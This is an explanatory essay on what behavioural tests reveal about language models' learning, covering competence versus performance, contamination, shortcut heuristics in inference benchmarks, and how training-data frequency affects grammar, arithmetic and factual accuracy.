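# What behavioural tests show about what language models have learned

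## How a test result becomes a claim about what a model has learned

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It gets its abilities from training on a very large amount of writing. Programmers don't write its grammar rules or facts into the code, so researchers who want to know what it has learned can't look them up there and mostly test the model instead. In a behavioural test, researchers choose the inputs and judge the model only by its outputs, or by the probabilities it gives to possible outputs. They use the pattern of right and wrong answers to infer whether the model has learned, for instance, a rule for matching verbs to their subjects or just a stock of common phrases.

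In many of these tests, models do better on common words, facts, answers and tasks than on rare ones. Some researchers conclude that models match patterns and have no general rules. Others reply that the test was unfair, or that people would do badly too. They disagree partly about the results, but much of the dispute is about how far answers to a few hundred questions can support a claim about an ability.

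### How models learn

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. These adjustments serve only to reduce prediction error, so the model may store a whole sentence if that lowers the error, or form a general rule if that lowers it more. Common phrases drive more adjustments than rare ones. This is the simplest reason to expect data dependence, the degree to which success on a test item depends on how often it, or something like it, appeared in the training data.

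Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It can turn a program that continues text into one that answers requests.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so the written steps help it much as pen and paper help a student with long division. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the usual kind of language model, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if they must answer at once. Reasoning models are trained further, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, to write a long chain of thought first. The meaning of these models' results is disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is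 AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts an OpenAI reasoning model's solution of a famous open mathematical problem with an Apple team's report that such models' accuracy collapses on certain puzzles.

### Where the tests come from

Psychologists have long studied infants and animals, who cannot explain themselves, by arranging situations and watching how they respond. Linguists compare reactions to sentences that differ in a single feature. Software engineers do something similar in black-box testing, where they give a program chosen inputs and check the outputs without looking at the code.

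*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted software engineers' behavioural testing to language programs with a method called CheckList. Researchers had usually trained a program on one part of a dataset and measured its accuracy on the rest. Both parts share the same quirks, so the score can overstate the program's ability, and a single percentage doesn't show where the errors are. CheckList instead uses a grid, with capabilities such as vocabulary or negation as rows and types of test as columns. A minimum functionality test checks one behaviour with many simple examples. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, and a directional test makes one that should shift the answer in a known direction. Google's commercial program for judging whether a text is positive or negative changed its answer in 20.8% of cases when testers changed only a place name.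 When they added an insult, its answer became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

In the same study, RoBERTa, a research model, scored 94.8% on the standard held-out data but failed 95.4% of test sentences like "This aircraft is not private", where the right verdict is neutral. Most of those failures probably reflect the lack of a neutral label in its fine-tuning data and have little to do with negation. The data had only positive and negative labels, and the testers counted a verdict as neutral when the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. RoBERTa also failed 81.8% of neutral sentences with no negation in them. On sentences of the form "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", it failed only 7.2% of the time, while the four other programs failed between 84.8% and 100%.

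### Competence and performance

A test records what a system does, but the claim drawn from it is about what the system is able to do. Linguists call these performance and competence, terms introduced in Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is the use of language in real situations. Speakers often make false starts and break rules because their memory is limited and their attention wanders. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker without these limits, so linguists have to infer the rules from imperfect speech.

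Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, mainly programs that classify images, and borrowed the method from developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect the floating object to fall and that they drop toys because of poor motor control. Other failures persist under a fairer test. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract needed to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but never the syntax, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the underlying competence.

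Firestone draws three rules for a fair comparison from such work: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on humans, or give each a task suited to it. An image classifier can give a meaningless pattern an absurd label such as "crossword puzzle" because it must pick from a fixed list, and people who had to choose from the same list tended to agree with it more often than chance would predict. However, nine image networks performed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same, even though they had been trained on the task and had the same two possible answers as people. Firestone accepts that as a deep difference between the networks and people.

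Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a language model, and distinguish performance from competence instead. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily suspect a model of succeeding without competence but seldom consider that it might have failed despite having it. They call this anthropocentric bias and describe two forms. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a failure always means the competence is missing. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be general or genuine.

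*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the linguistic version, in which researchers dismiss people's slips as mere performance errors but expect near-perfect scores from a model. According to the paper, researchers could either make some of the same allowance for models or also count human errors made under matched conditions.

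An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a researcher testing grammar can ask a model which of two sentences is better English and have it reply "1" or "2", or can skip the question and check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Both methods test grammar, but the first also requires the model to interpret an instruction and report a judgement. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared such methods on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This relationship between the gap and model size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick questions that invite a wrong intuitive answer. In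 one model that they followed through training, the less demanding tests also showed the ability earlier.

None of those models was fine-tuned. Today's assistants follow simple instructions easily, so this demand presumably matters less now, though long outputs and odd formats may still matter.

This reasoning can turn into excuse-making, since someone attached to the idea that a model can add could blame every wrong sum on performance. Millière and Rathkopf offer a partial safeguard by requiring that an auxiliary demand actually lower the score and be conceptually separate from the ability in question. Hu and Frank illustrate the second condition with arithmetic, where larger numbers make the problem itself harder, while putting it in a story changes the auxiliary demands. Nim's case suggests also requiring anyone who blames an obstacle to remove it and test again.

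*Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin, by which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Requiring reliability excludes lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin add that the success must not be a coincidence, which excludes answers that come from memorisation or from gaming the test. "Tries" is vague, since a model has no obvious counterpart of effort. In practice the word refers to elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, examples or training that a researcher uses to get a model to show an ability it has.

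### One addition test, two results

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and it gets 960 right. The researcher then gives it 1,000 sums of two eight-digit numbers, and it gets 300 right. Each result has more than one possible explanation, although the obvious conclusion from the first is that the model has learned to add, and from the second that it has not.

| Result | Rival explanation | How it could arise in the addition test | A check |
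|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Memorised items | The model stored individual sums that occur in ordinary text | Draw numbers from a range too large to store |
| Success | Shortcut | No problem needs a carry, and the model adds each column separately | Include sums with several carries |
| Success | Contamination | A website published the test with its answers before training | Write new problems after training ends |
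| Failure | Poor elicitation | The prompt demands the answer at once | Allow a chain of thought, or show worked examples |
| Failure | Auxiliary demand | A story problem spells the numbers out in words | Set the same sums in digits |
| Failure | Refusal | The model recommends a calculator and gives no sum | Count refusals apart from wrong sums |
| Failure | Faulty items | The answer key has errors, or the scoring program rejects "1,204" for "1204" | Check a sample by hand |

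The score depends heavily on the choice of items. A program that adds each column and ignores carries scores 100% if no sum needs a carry. On random three-digit numbers it scores about 30%, because the units and the tens each avoid a carry 55% of the time. The range of numbers also matters, because a large model could store many of the answers for the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but the roughly 8 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers are far too many to store.

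Contamination differs from ordinary memorisation in that the training data contains the test itself or a close copy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even one copy of a test in the pretraining text can inflate the score. The survey also warns that flaws in how a test is set up can greatly raise or lower scores.

Some models also seem to fall between memorising and understanding. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant lookup table of sums would not be competent at addition, while one with a general algorithm would be, even if no human would add that way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Nikankin and others, who looked inside language models and found a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, many small pieces that each handle a narrow numerical pattern. A model with enough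 of these pieces could pass the three-digit test and still fail on longer numbers.

It is therefore worth varying a test before trusting it. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) studied tests of whether a program can work out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Language models did well on the standard versions but often failed to generalise as a person would when the context changed slightly. Different tests of this ability also ranked the models differently, which suggests that the tests were not all measuring the same thing.

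The failures on eight-digit sums need as much care to interpret, because longer numbers mean more digits to read and copy as well as more steps. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes chain length in its ordering tests as a measure of input size and presentation load, so its results do not isolate the capacity for multi-step inference. The way text is split into tokens also complicates the interpretation of failures. A model may receive "strawberry" as three chunks with no direct access to the letters, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens a failure to count them to a limit of perception rather than thought.

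An obstacle to good performance can even lie inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf cite Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network developed a circuit that solved the problem in general, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering. Its scores on new problems stayed low until further training removed the memorised answers.

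Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can confirm the presence of a capability but not its absence. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* says that finite samples can reveal failures but cannot certify correctness across an unbounded family of problems. Both are right, because they concern different claims. The first is about claims such as "The model can add, given the right conditions". Reliable success supports that claim once rival explanations have been ruled out, but no number of failures refutes it, because some untried prompt might work. The second is about claims such as "The model adds correctly whatever the numbers", which a single wrong sum refutes and no list of right ones proves. Many disputes about models arise because people offer evidence against the second kind of claim as evidence against the first.

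Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence: how a model behaves, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether its output changes when researchers alter that activity. They rate the third kind strongest but note that it is scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's parameters, which limits most of it to small models and narrow tasks.

### What "it depends on its data" can mean

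Every language model depends on its training data in some sense, so describing a model this way is not very informative without specifying how. The description can stand for three quite different claims, and each predicts its own pattern of errors.

One possible explanation for a model's correct answers to sums is that it repeats stored text. If so, it should get a sum right when that sum was in the training text and usually fail on similar sums that were not. For example, it might answer 347 + 288 correctly but get 347 + 289 wrong. Carries should make no difference, because a hard sum is no harder to look up than an easy one. Wrong answers should often be the stored answers to similar questions.

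Another possibility is that the model does better on common cases, which it can do even if it has a working method. Accuracy should then rise gradually with frequency, even among sums of equal difficulty, and the wrong answers should tend to be familiar numbers, such as 1,000 in place of 1,001. GPT-4 fits this pattern in an experiment that van Duijn and colleagues cite. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% of the time when it was improbable.

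The remaining claim is that the model learned a general procedure from many examples. In that case the model needs the data to learn the procedure, but how often a particular sum appeared should not affect the answer. Errors should reflect the steps of the procedure, becoming more common with more digits and carries, and many wrong answers should be off by a single lost carry. This kind of learning can depend heavily on which examples the model sees. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of the board game Othello in which a model trained on randomly generated games passed tests of whether it had a coherent picture of the game, while one trained on human championship games did not. Random play reaches positions that sensible players avoid. The first model's success depended on its training data, but the model was not simply repeating that data.

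The three can occur together, as they did in the network with both a general circuit and leftover memorised answers. They are easy to confuse because common items tend to be easy. Small numbers appear more often in text than large numbers and take fewer steps to add, so a model's score could drop as the numbers grow either because it favours common cases or because it follows a general procedure and sometimes makes mistakes. To tell which, a researcher has to compare common and rare sums with the same number of digits and carries.

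## Grammar tests: rules, word frequency and shortcuts

Grammar lends itself to this kind of comparison, because the rule that a verb must agree with its subject applies to rare verbs exactly as it does to common ones. Researchers usually test it with minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
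- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

The model passes this item if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" the model gives "are" a probability of 0.05 and "is" 0.02. It will almost certainly pass. Both probabilities are low because many other words could come next, but that doesn't affect the result. The nearest noun is singular and "is" is more common than "are", so a model that relied on either clue would fail.

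In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg used sentences from Wikipedia to test agreement in LSTMs, a type of network that came before the transformer. In 2020 Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which covers a range of grammatical phenomena. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on small amounts of text, still uses BLiMP for one of its nine English scores. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten entries from the track that limits the training corpus to 10 million words. In September 2026 those entries scored between 67.13% and 73.11% on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50%.

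A score of 70% could come from a model that has learned the rules but applies them unreliably, or from one that is accurate on some words and at chance on the rest. Researchers need to know what was in the training text to tell these apart.

### How often the verb appeared

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021), Wei, Garrette and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words, from scratch on Wikipedia so that they could count every word in its training text. They tested it on 23,298 sentences from the 2016 work and about 7.5 million nonsense sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". In a nonsense sentence, only the subject shows which verb form is right. BERT chose the wrong form in 3.2% of the ordinary sentences and 16.8% of the nonsense ones. One of the researchers tried 154 nonsense items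 and got one wrong.

BERT learned something more general than a list of which verbs go with which subjects. On nonsense sentences, its error rate was 17.6% for subject-verb pairs that had never occurred together in training, compared with 15.6% for pairs that had. If BERT had only stored a list, it would have had to guess on the unseen pairs, which would give an error rate of 50%.

Yet word frequency strongly affected BERT's accuracy. When the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the other form, BERT got 2.2% of nonsense sentences wrong. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, it got 62.5% wrong. For example, "long" appears 490 times as often as "longs", and BERT made no errors when "long" was correct but was wrong 98.5% of the time when "longs" was correct.

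These figures are correlations, and frequent words differ from rare ones in other ways. "Long", for example, is mostly an adjective, so its count is a poor measure of how often it appeared as a verb in BERT's training text. Forms that are common in absolute terms also tend to be more common than their partners, which makes the effects of absolute and relative frequency hard to separate. To address this, Wei and colleagues changed the training text. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back a fixed number of examples of each, with singular and plural forms in equal numbers, and trained a new BERT for each number of examples. The test sentences and the verbs' meanings, spellings and other uses stayed the same, so if accuracy changes in a consistent direction as the count rises, the count is very probably the cause.

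These are the error rates on nonsense sentences:

| Times each verb form appeared in training | Error, subject and verb had occurred together | Error, they had not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 14.5% |

The top figure in the middle column is based on only 672 sentences, but the two columns are close for verbs with ten or more examples. For verbs of the same frequency, it hardly matters whether the verb appeared with that subject in training. BERT needed somewhere between 10 and 100 examples to learn a verb, and could then use it with new subjects. A person could in principle do this from a single example, since "All of the dogs dax" is enough to show that "dax" is plural.

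In a second set of runs, Wei and colleagues kept the count of the correct form constant and varied the count of its competitor. Errors rose as the competitor became more common. They also trained small classifiers to read from BERT's internal activity whether the subject and the verb form were singular or plural. For rare verbs, the classifiers' errors roughly matched BERT's, which suggests that BERT had learned the rule but not which verb form was singular and which was plural. This doesn't explain the errors on verbs with one form much more common than the other, because the classifier could still identify the form's number and BERT chose the common form anyway. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT had a rule that was overridden by a preference for the common form, or had no rule for those cases. Either way, BERT generalised to new pairs but strongly favoured common forms, and a test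 made up of common verbs would have shown only the generalisation.

### Removing a construction from the corpus

The verb experiments varied how often a word appeared, but a more drastic test is to remove a grammatical pattern altogether. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. Their 100-million-word corpus, from an earlier BabyLM competition, contained 2,448 of these phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained small transformers on the full corpus, then deleted all 2,448 and trained again.

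An item counted as correct only if the model scored a phrase such as "a beautiful five days" above four damaged versions of it: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score corrected for how common the individual words were, and none of the 2,027 test phrases appeared in the training data. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and models trained without the construction got 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent. Ranking the five versions at random would put the right one first 20% of the time, so 20% is probably the fairer baseline. The 47% score is far above both. Their search program might have missed a few examples of the construction, so they also repeated the experiment with 300 simulated missed phrases, and the results barely changed.

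To find out how models could learn a construction missing from their training data, Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases that treat a quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time". This made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a larger amount of random text had a smaller effect, and removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost none. The models were apparently generalising from particular kinds of related phrase.

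Word frequency explains part of the result. In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which by itself favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". Evening out those frequencies had one of the largest effects on the models' scores, and it also changed the scores of a simple program that only counts sequences of up to four words. But that program got 0% on the full test, so such counts can't fully explain the result. The experiment tested the form of one English construction, not whether the models knew what it meant.

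Other researchers have found that the kind of example matters as well as the number. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that training text with clauses inside other clauses leads a model to prefer rules based on sentence structure. In such text, a rule based on adjacent words predicts verbs poorly.

Language models also have to learn which constructions a verb doesn't allow. English speakers accept "She gave the library the books" but not "She donated the library the books", although nobody tells them that the second is wrong. One theory, called statistical preemption, is that they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" where the other form would have served equally well, and conclude that the other form isn't allowed. A rival theory, entrenchment, is that hearing a verb often in any construction makes people reluctant to use it in new ones. *Do Language Models Know What Not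 to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared verbs that have one dominant alternative construction with equally frequent verbs that don't. Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, penalised the unusual construction by 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a dominant alternative and 0.91 for the others (each bit halves the probability). The larger penalty for verbs with a dominant alternative favours preemption.

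They then fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences that changed the balance between the conventional and unusual forms for ten verbs. Tripling the frequency of the conventional form increased the penalty by 0.73 bits per word. Tripling that of the unusual form reduced it by only 0.29, and the penalty for ten control verbs hardly moved. The theory predicts this difference because it gives the established form a special ability to block the other. But GPT-2's pretraining text already favoured the conventional forms, so training on the unusual ones had to work against an existing preference. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that controlling the training text from the start, as Misra and Mahowald did, is the stronger test of how models acquire such preferences. Their experiment shows that changing the frequency of a competing form can shift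 a preference the model already has.

### Shortcuts in sentence inference

These experiments all compared probabilities for different wordings. Other tests require a model to use grammar to work out what follows from a sentence. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 examples. A model can do well on it by using a shortcut, which is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

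*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to catch this. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the test's 30,000 examples and the wrong answer on the other half. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. HANS also tests for two narrower shortcuts. One is to accept any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other is to accept any complete clause, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

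Four models trained on MNLI all scored well on its own test, with BERT at about 84%. On HANS, they were nearly perfect where the shortcuts give the right answer. Where the shortcuts fail, most scores were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and were about equally accurate whether the shortcuts worked or failed, so people's mistakes don't seem to come from these shortcuts.

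BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, although other researchers had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires it to tell subjects from objects. It probably had the grammatical information but hadn't learned to use it for inference, because the word-overlap shortcut usually worked on its training set, MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, BERT did very well on HANS, though some of the improvement was narrow. In one run they included passive sentences where the answer was "doesn't imply" and left out those where it was "implies". BERT then got all the sentences of the omitted kind wrong, apparently because it had replaced the old shortcut with a new one.

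The follow-up is even more awkward for anyone who wants to read a rule off a score. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All started from the same pretrained model. Only the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small final layer differed. The table gives the copies' accuracy on MNLI's standard test and on four kinds of HANS item where word overlap gives the wrong answer:

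| Test | First sentence | Sentence it doesn't imply | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | | | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
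| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The 261 examples that contradict the shortcut make up less than 0.1% of the MNLI training set. If the standard test has the same mix, a copy that got all such examples right would score less than a tenth of a percentage point higher than one that got them all wrong. Very different models can therefore get the same score, and one that scores 84% on MNLI could be using the shortcut, a better rule, or something in between.

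A single HANS score is not much better as evidence about BERT in general. Across all the items where word overlap misleads, the copies scored from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Two laboratories that each trained one copy could easily get 15% and 40% and draw opposite conclusions about the same model. Every copy failed the passives, however, so a general claim about how BERT trained on MNLI handles them seems safe.

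*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies. The better and worse copies occupied separate regions of the space of possible parameter values, so they had probably learned different solutions, rather than the same one with varying success. But even the best copies scored only slightly above chance overall, so none had reliably learned the right rule.

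BERT still behaves this way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinary BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% (± 9.8 points) on the hard word-overlap items. A method that looks for shortcuts in the training data and tries to reduce the model's use of them raised the score on the hard items to 54.3%, but with a spread of 18.9 points between runs.

Newer models rely less on word overlap, at least in one logic test that unintentionally allowed the same shortcut. *JustLogic* (2025) re-scored models on only the items that the shortcut gets wrong. GPT-4o fell from 65.6% to 55.1%, and the much stronger GPT-5.5 fell from 88.8% to 83.2%. On MNLI, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy when the researchers deleted all the nouns, and 71% when they deleted the verbs. Grok 4.7, a reasoning model that the paper treats as an exception to the general pattern,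 still kept 43% and 60%. These figures are harder to interpret than HANS scores because the model may be using a shortcut or remembering the test items, but sometimes the remaining words are enough to infer the answer legitimately.

### Asking for a judgement

HANS shows that a model can pass a test without the ability the test was meant to measure. With grammar, it is also easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model lacks an ability that the test merely hid. Most people now test a model by asking it questions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) examines whether this gives the same results as measuring probabilities directly. A prompt might quote "The keys to the cabinet" and ask what word is most likely to come next. A model that perfectly understood the question and could report its own predictions would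 give each of "is" and "are" the same probability after this prompt as when it simply continued the sentence.

Hu and Levy ran both methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The grammar items came from BLiMP and a similar collection. The direct method nearly always did best. Models that scored above chance judged grammar more accurately when the prompt showed both sentences of a pair than when it showed one alone. The less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less closely its results tracked the direct ones. Hu and Frank later found that such gaps tend to be smaller in larger models.

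Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge rare constructions and concluded from its answers that it lacked understanding even of very common words. Hu and Levy reply that a failure of this kind isn't conclusive, because the model may have the grammar but be unable to report on it. They suggest a version of the distinction between competence and performance, treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects any such distinction for language models. He argues that a person who slips can recover with more time, whereas a model's output follows directly from what it has learned, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or when they can write out their reasoning first. That seems a good answer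 to the claim that extra resources never help, although it doesn't show that every failure comes from a lack of resources.

The same problem arises in tests of whether a model can tell that someone holds a false belief. Van Duijn and colleagues, crediting Kouwenhoven and others (2026), note that a model without fine-tuning may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

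Hu and Levy did not include examples in their prompts. They also did not test chat models, because OpenAI's chat models did not expose the probabilities they needed. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also withdrew access to many of the probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models. When a company withholds these probabilities, outside researchers can test its models only by prompting them.

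Probabilities can also misrepresent what a model has learned about grammar. In the experiments on verb frequency, BERT gave the wrong form the higher probability when that form was much more common, even though its internal activity still indicated that the form was wrong. A researcher who relied on the direct method alone would have concluded that BERT didn't know the verb.

### Nested sentences

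A fair comparison between people and models also depends on how much help each gets. This came up in a dispute over sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated". The first noun goes with the last verb, so a reader has to hold "the painting" in mind while dealing with the artist. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) pairs that sentence with a version that has the verbs in the wrong order, "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". According to *Large Linguistic Models* (2023), sentences with clauses nested this way are grammatical but almost absent from ordinary text, partly because people find them hard to follow. Because they are so rare, a model can't get far on them by remembering phrases.

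Early results suggested a limit on how well language models handle subject-verb agreement. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes an LSTM that had developed a few specialised units to track singular and plural. The network handled long gaps between subject and verb but failed on some nested clauses. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people outperformed language models on difficult agreement items of this kind.

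As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lampinen noticed that the human subjects had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, roughly to match the people's practice. The models then did as well as the people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced.

The examples may have taught the models the answer instead of revealing an ability they already had, and a few examples may convey a trick that works only for sentences of the same shape. But the same is true of the practice with feedback that people received. Unless researchers test both groups with preparation, or both without it, the original gap is not evidence that people have a grammatical ability the models lack. Lampinen's result shows only that this comparison gave no reason to think the models handle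 nesting differently from people, not that they handle it the same way.

Agreement is also a narrow test, since the model only has to choose between two verb forms. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models questions such as who did what, and which event led to which, in sentences with up to six levels of nesting. Each plausible sentence had an implausible counterpart, like "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Three 2025 models that answered without reasoning first, from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google, scored about 80% at one level and between 24% and 52% at six. Plausibility made little difference at one or two levels, but from three levels on the models did better on plausible sentences, and the average gap passed 9 percentage points at six. The models were apparently relying more on what usually happens as the grammar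 became harder to follow. The reasoning versions were more accurate, though Madhusudan and colleagues found some of the same reliance on plausibility in the models' written reasoning.

These questions demand much more than agreement tests do, because a model must count the characters or reconstruct a chain of events. A wrong answer may therefore not mean that the model misread the grammar. The widening gap between plausible and implausible sentences is better evidence than the falling scores, because both kinds of sentence come with the same kinds of question. It is unclear whether people behave differently, since the human comparison had 24 volunteers, three for each of eight sentences, and stopped at four levels of nesting.

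## Arithmetic and facts: comparing accuracy with counts in the training text

Wei and colleagues could control how often BERT saw each verb because they trained it themselves. Retraining a large model for every count would cost too much, so researchers usually take a finished model whose training text is public and search that text. They count how often the number, name or fact in each test item occurs, group the items by count, and compare the model's accuracy across the groups. Accuracy that rises with the count is evidence of data dependence. But because this method doesn't change the training text, it can't by itself show that the counts cause the difference.

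### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) applied the method to arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. Their main model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. It was trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text. The researchers counted how often whole numbers appeared in the Pile and then asked 5,000 questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second from 1 to 50.

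They also had GPT-J convert units of time, such as hours to minutes. For each task they calculated a performance gap, which is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the items minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. For multiplication and addition, frequency here means how often the first number appears in the Pile. For conversions, it means how often the number appears within five words of the unit. These are the results with eight solved examples in the prompt:

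| Task | Accuracy | Performance gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 |
| Hours to minutes | 36.3% | 74.6 |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 |

The gap for multiplication means that GPT-J got at most 25.4% right on the rarest tenth of the numbers, though even these numbers appear millions of times in the Pile. When Razeghi and colleagues instead ranked the multiplications by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, the gap grew to 86 percentage points.

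Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. That comparison is more convincing than the table because both numbers have two digits. There are only about a hundred first numbers, so the most common tenth contains about ten, probably mostly single digits and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may not have eliminated every confounder.

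The gap disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. Perhaps GPT-J had learned that rule and could apply it to any number. But any gap must be small when accuracy is close to 100%, so it is hard to compare gaps between easy and hard tasks.

### Facts and the documents that contain them

Factual questions, such as where a poet was born, can't be answered by calculation, so they avoid the problem of long and short calculations. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the relevant documents for each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document is relevant if it mentions both Dante and Florence. They used software that matches names in a text to entries in a database, and it took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes.

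The largest model tested was BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz enthusiasts, it correctly answered 25% of the questions that had 10 relevant documents in its training text and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. The trend was the same for EleutherAI's models and on a second set of questions, called Natural Questions.

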